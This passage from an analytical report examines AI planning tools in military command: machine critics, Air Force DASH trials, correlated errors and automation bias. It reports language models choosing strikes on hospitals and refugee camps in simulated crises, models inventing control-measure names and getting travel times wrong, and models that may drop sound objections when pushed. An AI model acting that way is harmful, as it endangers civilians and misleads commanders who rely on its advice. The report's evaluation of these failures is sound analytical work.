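This matters for software because a machine critic's disagreement is always staged. The officers know it would have objected to any plan they chose, so they can routinely dismiss its objections. The experiment suggests looking first for real disagreement among the officers. Each officer could write down a preferred site before any discussion and before seeing the software's choice. If only the engineer prefers the southern bend, the software can help the engineer build the case for it. The argument then comes from someone who believes it and can answer questions about it.

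Chanin and Simko suggest almost the reverse. In their "dialectical exchange", two groups each develop a plan and then argue for the other group's plan. They hope this will make the debate less parochial. It might, but it also makes sincere advocates play a role, and the later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is a reason to be wary of the method.

A machine critic can also be persuasive and wrong. Suppose a staff's first choice is right 80 times in 100, and the software objects every time. If the objections lead the commander to correct half of the 20 wrong choices but abandon one in ten of the right ones, the commander gains 10 right choices and loses 8, a net gain of only 2. If the commander abandons one in seven of the right choices, the loss is more than 11, and the commander would have done better without the software. A persuasive critic can do more harm when the staff is more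 accurate, because there are more right choices to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Musi and colleagues cite a psychology study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 led people to give up firmly held conspiracy theories. The model was right in that case, but an equally persuasive model could presumably talk a commander out of a good plan. Musi and colleagues also cite research in which models struggled to recognise a valid counterargument without changing their whole position. A model asked to challenge a plan might therefore abandon a sound objection as soon as the commander pushed back. Both findings concern models that are now well out of date. Newer ones may hold a position better, which would make them less likely to drop a sound objection but would also make a wrong one harder to resist.

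As a remedy, Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every objection link to its source and show whether it has strong support or is speculation. The system should also show which conclusions would change if one premise changed. In the river example, an objection that enemy guns can reach the northern site should link to a sighting, with a time and place. If it links only to a template of how the enemy usually deploys, the staff can give it less weight, however well written it is.

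An even harder problem arises when the critic runs on the same model that wrote the plan. If that model treats an old survey as current, it may do so again when a staff officer asks it to find faults. The plan and the critique would then share the same mistake because they came from the same model, which is called a correlated error, and the staff would take the lack of objections as reassurance. Even separate agents may add little, as Vidra and colleagues found with their council of simple planning agents.

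Mixing models is the usual suggestion. Vasileiou and colleagues point to MArgE, a system that combines arguments from several language models so that one model's made-up claims count for less. This probably helps with errors specific to one model, but it helps less when all the models learned from similar text or read the same faulty map. Giving the critic different information, such as this morning's drone pictures instead of the stored survey, may help more than giving it a different model. A staff can also easily test its critic by planting a known error in a plan, such as a bridge rated for 20 tons on a route for 60-ton tanks, and seeing whether the critic finds it.

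A person with different experience is still the most independent critic available. Gerber proposes training every planner to test assumptions, starting with a module of perhaps two hours, and keeping permanent red teams only at commands that plan continuously for complex regions. The training would also help officers stay able to raise objections themselves, a skill they may lose if they leave every objection to the software.

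None of this helps if the commander can ignore the result, as happened at Central Command. Gerber proposes borrowing a rule from the American intelligence agencies. Since 2015 they have had to identify the core assumptions in their analysis, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. Applied to military planning, the rule would require staffs to bring a red team's findings to the commander and write down their reasons for rejecting any of them. Gerber also proposes auditing the main assumptions at every plan review, and using forecasts to trigger extra reviews when, for instance, a partner's army starts to weaken.

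A rule alone might not be enough. A 2004 law required American intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, but about a decade later one in three of the analysts in Coulthart's survey had never used them. Those who had training in the techniques, or thought them valuable, were more likely to use them. Written reasons can also become a formality. A planner with many machine-generated objections to answer and little time will probably write "considered and rejected" for each one. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research group Data & Society which found that organisations often use red teaming for the sake of appearances.

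The software therefore needs a limit on how many objections reach the commander. A staff might forward only those that, if true, would change the choice of plan, and make a named officer responsible for each answer. At the river, that could leave two objections, one about the range of the enemy's guns and one about the bridging vehicles. The commander can still reject both, but must do so knowingly and with the reason recorded.

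## What the trials show about speed and consistency

The published trials clearly show that machines can list options in seconds. They provide much less evidence on how soon a commander can then decide, and almost none on whether the operation goes better. Supporters of hybrid and dialectical frameworks usually assume that software makes planning faster and more consistent, and the trials bear out only part of that assumption.

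Most of the headline figures from trials measure only how quickly software produces options. They don't measure how quickly the commander decides or how good the outcome is. If software produces ten plans for a river crossing in a minute, but the commander still needs three hours to choose one and issue the order, the decision is hardly any faster. The crossing may then fail because the banks are too soft.

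### The US Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known figures come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of two-week experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since April 2025. Companies build tools there and military crews test them. Each sprint covers one small part of the command process, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

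In the DASH 3 trial in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators used tools from six companies and one military software team to generate courses of action for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the tools took less than a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard.

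This compares the best machine with typical human performance. Henley gives no viability figure for the other tools or for the best human crew. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results can also overstate how good it is, because part of its lead may be luck. If seven equally good tools each produced viable options 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 options from each, the top-scoring tool would typically get about 90%.

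The official account doesn't give the number of options judged, either. If the crews had produced 25 options and 12 were viable, their true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 67%. Even 67% is far below 97%, so the machine's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also depends on what counted as a separate option. A tool that generates one sound plan and 29 slight variations on it could be credited with 30 viable options while giving the commander only one idea.

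A commander doesn't need every option to be viable anyway. If each human option has an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that a set of three includes at least one viable plan is:

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 0.86

It is hard to know which plan that is. A higher viability rate still helps, because there are fewer bad plans to find and a careless choice is less dangerous.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets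 of missile and jammer performance, but the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Software's better recall is a real advantage, since wars also bring unfamiliar problems. Still, the 48% figure is a poor guide to how an experienced staff would perform in its own field.

The best tool also had a lot of help from its developers, who standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The one-minute figure appears to cover only generating the plans, not this preparation, some of which a headquarters would have to repeat whenever the data changed. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

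Weather had already caused problems in DASH 2, two months earlier, when the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams and were about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the sprint, gave a more mixed account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were completely viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

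Both accounts can be true, because software can match human accuracy and still produce many bad plans if the humans do too. But someone who read only the press release would probably expect the machine's plans to be usable. The option counts don't match either, since ten is about three times three, not 30 times. One figure may cover a whole session and the other a single problem, but neither account explains the difference.

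Software can produce more options than an officer could quickly check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The press release also mentions a tool whose recommendations were 70% valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If 30% of 300 options were invalid, an officer would have 90 bad ones to find. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so the software would have to filter out most of them first.

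Developers in DASH 2 compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but the published figures describe what the tools produced. An army deciding whether to buy a tool would learn more from team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with machine advice. A crew that is right 48% of the time alone, given a tool that is right 97% of the time, might match the tool by accepting its options, do worse by rejecting good ones, or do better by spotting the few bad ones. The DASH 3 figures give the accuracy of crews and tools separately, so they don't show which of these happens.

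### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force tested several tools in sequence for the first time, in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool identified what incoming reports described, another matched it with available weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the tools.

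This is closer to a measure of decision speed because it covers a piece of work from start to finish. But it is one officer's estimate, and the team had gained a week's practice by then. Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the data analysis was continuing.

Chaining tools also lets errors build up. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. If the first tool mistakes a column of ambulances for supply trucks, the second may select a weapon well suited to attacking that column.

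The next DASH experiment produced even fewer numbers. The Air Force announced its completion on 8 September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, and the scenarios involved logistics and rules of engagement that changed during the run. In the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), lead researcher Elizabeth Frost concludes that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. That could be a large benefit if operators use their spare attention to check the plans. But the account gives no figures for speed, viability or workload, so the experiment can't confirm or correct the results of DASH 3.

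Ohlund wants later experiments to use ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These problems would be more like real command but harder to score, because judges may disagree about which plan is best.

### From a fast option to a finished order

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, making that one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8%.

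Suppose the brigade at the river takes five hours from receiving its mission to issuing an order, and spends 19 minutes of that drafting the three crossing plans. Software that drafts them in one minute saves 18 minutes, or 6% of the total. But if the software offers 40 plans and the staff spends half a minute on each, reviewing them takes 20 minutes, and the brigade ends up slightly slower than before. The U.S. Army's research laboratory hopes that its COA-GPT software can cut planning from days or hours to seconds. That might be true of the drafting, but people will still need time to read and compare the plans.

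Software can save more time on slow clerical work. The brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that wrote three orders in about 23 hours each used it mainly for this, according to three of its officers in an account for the Modern War Institute. One tool extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its subordinate units a complete warning order within an hour. Later, the plans officer explained the operation aloud at a map for twenty minutes while another tool transcribed it. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's standard format.

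The officers built the courses of action themselves, a step that DASH 3 gave to machines, and used machines for the steps around it. Their account is better evidence about decision speed than the Air Force's figures because they timed the whole process three times, from receiving a mission to finishing an order.

The account is still weak evidence of how much time the software saved. Officers who had introduced the tools wrote it, and they had no comparison brigade. They report that most brigades are slower but give no figures, and don't describe how well the three plans worked in the mock battles. The tools also ran on a connected, unclassified network that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

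The software made some serious mistakes. It gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their movement), and invented names for control measures that weren't in the original order. It also got some travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. At the river, an error that large could mean the enemy's reserve arrives before the bridge is ready. The brigade's section chiefs caught the errors they report, but the account doesn't give the number of errors or the time spent looking for them. Human staffs make mistakes like these too, so without a comparison it is unclear whether the software made the orders more or less accurate.

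The brigade's officers used the saved time for conceptual work, while the crew in the May 2026 experiment used it to complete more taskings. A commander has to choose between these benefits. If a higher headquarters responds to faster staff work by asking for more plans, the staff may have no more time to think than before.

The time a crew saves can also be lost while its options wait for approval. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and has to prepare options for a general who does. Suppose the general needs ten minutes to consider each one. The general can easily keep up with one option an hour, but six from the same crew would fill the hour, and a second crew with the same tools would create a backlog. The general would then have to hire help, delegate authority or look at each option less carefully.

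### Trials at the staff colleges and the War College

A team can lose more time to a bad first option than it would save with a good one. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game set in the Pacific and held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a planning system from Scale AI that ran on GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first because earlier experiments had raised concerns. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

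The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and one of them still defended the plan because the machine had approved it. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They call their evidence anecdotal, and one team's experience can't show how often this happens. But it does show that the time until the first plan appears is a poor measure of the time until a team has a usable one.

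The Marine Corps Command and Staff College had difficulty getting officers to use a language model at all. During the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to one for four of the college's five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found from surveys and usage data that students relied on it mostly for mission analysis, early in the process, and later tended to ask each other instead. The few who kept using it reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned to write better prompts or because only those already getting good answers continued.

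Students also used it more outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer, for example, was keener to consult it when playing a logistics planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found its answers redundant. This fits the DASH 3 result, where software did very well against people working on unfamiliar problems. It also suggests that a headquarters full of specialists would gain less than the DASH 3 figures imply. But the Marine trial didn't measure planning time or plan quality, so it can't test this directly.

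In *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal, an instructor and two students describe their war-gaming trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. They gave a language model Army doctrine, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, then had it judge the outcome of each turn.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%, which the officers thought was far too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, they found that the estimate was based on full artillery and air support, as the scenario allowed, while they had unconsciously assumed that the support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with different assumptions.

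| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers concluded that the model's logic was sound. It responded sensibly in the reruns, where less support always meant heavier losses. But the officers compared the model only with itself and their own expectations, so the reruns can't show that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength. The more convincing benefit was that the officers exposed an assumption nobody had noticed by questioning a result they found implausible, which is what a dialectical framework should help people do.

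### The Chinese battalion agent

In April 2026, news outlets reported that a Chinese AI agent had made battalion commanders 43% faster. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim to a paper by Bo Huang and colleagues at China's National University of Defence Technology, which the journal *Command Control and Simulation* published on 12 March. The agent combines language models with live battlefield data to identify the most urgent information and what the commander still doesn't know.

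Researchers tested an AI agent against five military experts, with an average of 12 years of service, in a simulated beach landing. Under simulated jamming, the agent recalled vital data with more than 90% accuracy, a level the experts reportedly couldn't match.

It is unclear what the 43% refers to. The headline says the machine outperformed human commanders, but the article describes a command team that acted 43% faster "than before". The article's version would compare a team with the agent to a team without it, which is more useful to an army but doesn't show that the machine outperformed human commanders. "Faster" is also ambiguous. If a decision used to take 100 minutes, cutting the time by 43% would reduce it to 57 minutes, while making 43% more decisions in the same time would reduce it to only about 70.

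The test was very small, with five experts in one scenario, and CW Pakistan gives no measure of how good the faster decisions were. Readers also have reason to be careful with press coverage of this journal, which belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company. An earlier *South China Morning Post* article about one of its papers linked the technology company Baidu to military research, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) disputes that link.

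Even if the 43% figure is accurate, a simulation may overstate the benefit in war. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that software fed by human reports inherits their falsehoods. In disciplinary rules from the end of 2025, China's military leadership warned units against fabricating training results. An agent that combines reports in seconds will combine false ones just as quickly, for instance if a company commander exaggerates how much ammunition is left. Systems that rely mainly on sensors are less exposed.

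### Three kinds of consistency

Armies also hope that software will make decisions more consistent, but people use that word to mean at least three things: a system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, several staffs reach the same answer to the same problem, or a system always keeps to the law and the commander's intent. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, one that always recommends shelling a village gives repeatable advice that may be illegal.

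The Army staff college trial shows how fragile the first kind can be. For one course of action, the officers ran two copies of the model side by side, giving one a detailed list of every friendly action and the other a short description of the main effort and key tasks. The detailed prompt consistently favoured the friendly side, while the short one gave results the officers found much more realistic. Two staff officers could therefore put the same plan into the same software and get different results because one of them writes longer prompts. A fixed template would make the results more repeatable, but a template modelled on the detailed prompt would make every result too optimistic.

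None of these trials reports the second kind of consistency, agreement between staffs. A fairly simple test would have ten staffs plan the same crossing, five with software and five without, and have judges compare how much the plans in each group differ. Closer agreement would make it easier for neighbouring brigades to work together, but it could also make them easier for an enemy to predict.

The evidence on adherence to the law is better. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which language models played the opposing states. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. On each of 14 turns, each state chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, military strikes, strikes on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations,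 and five options for striking purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A state that picked its actions at random would choose about seven civilian strikes per run, so the models were avoiding them to some extent, but not reliably. Gemini broke the rule against attacking civilians in about five of its 30 runs, even though the opening crisis differed only in location. A commander who had seen it follow the rule ten times might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it always would.

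The models also chose deadlier strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are only good for comparing models or stages of a crisis, but they suggest that a short test could make a model look safer than it is. A headquarters that spends days revising its plans with the same software would be closer to the late turns than to the early ones.

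Location had little effect on strikes on civilian targets but more on strikes on dual-use targets, which Gemini chose 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. The law is the same in both places, so a commander would find such a difference hard to defend.

These models are old, and they were choosing actions for a whole state instead of advising an officer. Half of the options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current military system would recommend an unlawful attack. The differences between the models matter more, because they suggest that an army's choice of supplier affects its legal risk.

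A simple rule could eliminate the strikes on purely civilian targets, since software can remove hospitals and refugee camps from the target list. Dual-use targets are harder to handle this way. The old road bridge might carry enemy tanks in the morning and refugees in the afternoon, and whether the brigade may destroy it depends on what it carries and what destroying it would achieve. All three models chose many more dual-use strikes than purely civilian ones, and a fixed list cannot be used to determine which dual-use strikes were lawful.

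Aggression also differed in an earlier exercise at the Army War College, on 1 July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf report that Army strategists had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyberattack, and that their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The exercise doesn't show which policy was better, because nobody played out the consequences.

### When every headquarters makes the same mistake

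The lead facilitator of that exercise noticed that none of the students had mentioned Taiwan, although it was clearly relevant. Donovan hadn't mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise with GPT-4o is weak evidence for that, especially as the students missed it too. A simpler explanation is that everyone worked from the same scenario documents, which never mentioned Taiwan, and this would make the omission a correlated error.

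Correlated error is the main danger of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers depend on one system. Imagine ten brigades that each have to judge whether a river bank can carry tanks. In one army, ten planners judge independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time. In another, all ten brigades accept the answer of a single model, which is wrong 10% of the time on a problem that they share. The chance that all ten independent planners are wrong is:

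0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

When the shared model is wrong, everyone is wrong, so the chance is one in ten.

| | Ten independent planners | Ten users of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of brigades that are wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that no brigade is wrong | 11% | 90% |
| Chance that more than half are wrong | 0.6% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

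By most standards, the model is the better choice. It halves the average number of mistakes, and nine times out of ten there are none. If each failed crossing does the army about the same harm, the army should use the model. But if it can survive two failed crossings and not ten, it might sensibly prefer the less accurate planners. An army can't make this choice from a test that reports only average accuracy, as DASH 3 did.

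Human planners are never fully independent either, because they attend the same schools, read the same doctrine and often use the same map. Suppose the map misleads all ten planners 5% of the time, and their other mistakes are independent and bring each planner's overall error rate to 20%. The chance that they all fail together is then about one in 20, instead of one in ten million. The model is still twice as likely to cause a complete failure, but most of the difference in the table came from assuming that people make independent mistakes. An army that wants to know how much risk a shared model adds would first have to measure how often its officers already make the same mistakes.

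An enemy makes shared errors worse. If ten brigades all use software that classifies trucks driving away from a river as a withdrawal, the enemy can fool them all with the same trick, whereas if their planners had different blind spots, discovering one would help the enemy against only one brigade. The enemy can also test the trick on one brigade and save it for when it matters most.

Using different models in different headquarters would help, provided their errors differ. The software that linked the tools in the Air Force's May 2026 experiment could make this easier, because it lets the service combine and replace products from competing companies. But Ohlund also wants to use it to select the best products. If every headquarters then installs the same one, the army will again have a monoculture, even though several companies competed to supply it.

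The other safeguard is for users to check the model's answer. If each of the ten brigades has an independent 50% chance of catching the model's error, for instance by sending an engineer to test the bank, the chance that all ten fail drops from one in ten to about one in 10,000. If each has only a 10% chance, that chance is still about one in 29.

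## How automation bias weakens the human check

Hybrid and dialectical frameworks both depend on a person catching the software's mistakes, and automation bias makes that less likely. The bias is also hard to detect from outside, because a commander's signature on an order doesn't show whether they considered the plan for ten seconds or an hour.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

An error of commission means following wrong advice. At the river, the software recommends crossing at the southern bend, and the staff sends the tanks there even though a drone picture on the next screen shows the banks under water. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert. The software marks eleven of the twelve enemy positions on the far bank, and nobody looks for the last one because the map seems complete.

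Errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission, because wrong advice at least gives an officer something to examine. They are also harder to study, and most of the experiments below test only errors of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both errors occurred with older automation in aviation and monitoring work, and that automation bias persists when people make decisions with AI, such as in medical diagnosis.

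Automation bias means relying on a system more than its record and the available checks justify. Accepting bad advice isn't always a sign of this bias. If a system is usually right and there is no way to check its advice, following it can be sensible even though it will sometimes go wrong.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents a case study of three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

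In automatic engagement mode, Patriot fires on threats that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, and a person must decide whether to fire. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, so requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake.

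The Army had made that approval likely. Its 2002 guidance treated automatic engagement as the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Training emphasised rote drills more than judgement. The Army also remembered Patriot as a success from the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

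Automation bias was only part of the cause, since even a more sceptical operator would have seen a friendly aircraft shown on the screen as a threat. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, described a series of failures by people and machines and also faulted the system's displays, software and operating rules.

A commander choosing a crossing site has hours rather than seconds to decide, so the Patriot case doesn't apply directly to planning. But a default setting, rote training and a good reputation could just as easily weaken the human check on a planning tool.

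### Why people stop checking

Checking takes attention, and a busy staff has little of it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders receive information quickly, assume the machine has already vetted it, and move on. This argument is based on experience, but it has some experimental support. In a nine-country experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people who received advice changed their answers about three percentage points more often when the task was harder. The effect is small, and the harder rounds don't separate time pressure from difficulty.

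A system's good record also discourages people from checking it. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is awkward for armies, which want the most accurate software. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, an officer who carefully checks 50 of its recommendations has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, and might reasonably decide that the effort was wasted.

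Rank probably makes automation bias worse. A captain must explain why they rejected a recommendation that division headquarters has already endorsed, but can blame the software if they follow it and it fails. Organisations without a military hierarchy can also defer too much to software. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because of a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues write that people accepted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, which meant believing that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud.

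There is less experimental evidence on rank than on reliability. The aircraft and drone experiments below did not include a superior who had already endorsed the machine's recommendation, so they may understate how often a junior officer would give in.

### What a human check adds

Team accuracy, or how often the final decision is right, depends on more than how good the machine and the person are separately. For decisions that have a right answer:

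team accuracy = a[c + (1 − c)h₁] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h₂

The terms are:

- a is the machine's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right.
- c is how often the person accepts right advice.
- w is how often the person accepts wrong advice.
- h₁ is the person's own accuracy after rejecting right advice.
- h₂ is the person's own accuracy after rejecting wrong advice.

The first half of the formula covers cases where the machine is right. The person either accepts the advice, or rejects it, reworks the problem and perhaps returns to the same answer. The second half covers cases where the machine is wrong. The team then succeeds only if the person rejects the advice and finds a right answer, which isn't guaranteed when there are several wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, rejecting the advice means choosing the other one, so h₁ is 0 and h₂ is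 1.

With illustrative values of a = 0.9, c = 0.95, w = 0.7, h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.5, the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions. The staff rejects 45 of those 900 correct recommendations, but still reaches the right answer in 36 cases and gets 9 wrong. The staff also rejects 30 of the machine's 100 wrong recommendations and finds the right answer in 15 cases. The team therefore corrects only 15% of the machine's errors and gets 906 decisions right, a score of 0.906, compared with 0.900 without any human check.

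The table varies these invented values but keeps h₁ at 0.8 and h₂ at 0.5.

| Staff and machine | a | c | w | Machine errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 decisions | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting staff | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 15 | 9 | 0.906 |
| Careful staff | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 35 | 9 | 0.926 |
| Suspicious staff | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 35 | 72 | 0.863 |
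| Trusting staff, better machine | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 0.982 |

Lowering w from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the score to 0.926, as long as the staff keeps accepting right advice. If general suspicion lowers c to about 0.84, the whole gain disappears. An army needs officers who can tell good advice from bad, which is much harder to teach than suspicion.

In the last row, the check lowers accuracy from 0.99 to about 0.98. With the trusting staff's habits, this happens once the machine is right more than about 94% of the time, because so few errors remain that the staff spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones. The check may still be worth keeping, since the formula gives every decision the same weight, and stopping one unlawful strike may justify spoiling ten traffic decisions.

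The formula can also cover omissions if we treat an unmarked patch of map as advice that nothing is there. The value of w is likely to be very high for such advice, since nothing prompts anyone to disagree.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant practised on five pictures of aircraft, then classified ten more as friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and some of the identifying features were hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The instructions described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

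Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of AI increased. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but some of the advice was right, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and the results are weaker evidence of misplaced reliance than of reliance in general.

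*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets took the test in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

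Those percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The study's statistical model estimates that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These figures are closer to w and far below the illustrative 0.7.

It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to trust their own answers. Their advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI, but the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022, and the study had no group of cadets without the training. The civilians hardly distinguished between a well-tested adviser and one still in testing, but the cadets changed their answers more often for the well-tested one (8.5% against 4.6%), which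 suggests good judgement.

People deferred much more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but the participants did not know that its advice was random.

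In two experiments, uninformed advice from a robot made people considerably worse at deciding whom to kill. In the first, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for first answers overall. In the second, conducted online with 423 people, they reversed their answer 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

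The reversal rates cover all disagreements, including those where the robot was right, so they aren't direct estimates of w. Those who gave in had also been less sure of themselves to begin with. Participants could not check the robot's answer, because the symbol had gone and they never learned whether earlier answers were right, whereas the West Point cadets could still see useful features. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the results, though the tasks and the people differed too. If so, an officer at the river who can look at this morning's pictures of the bank is in a much better position than one who has only the software's score for it.

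Working with an adviser for months doesn't seem to make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they chose, their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 48% of the cadets changed their choice.

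The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence on the first choice, so this looks more like ordinary openness to advice than a particular susceptibility to machines. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, if many officers side with the most recent recommendation, the order of a staff's arguments could matter as much as their quality.

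### When people reject good advice

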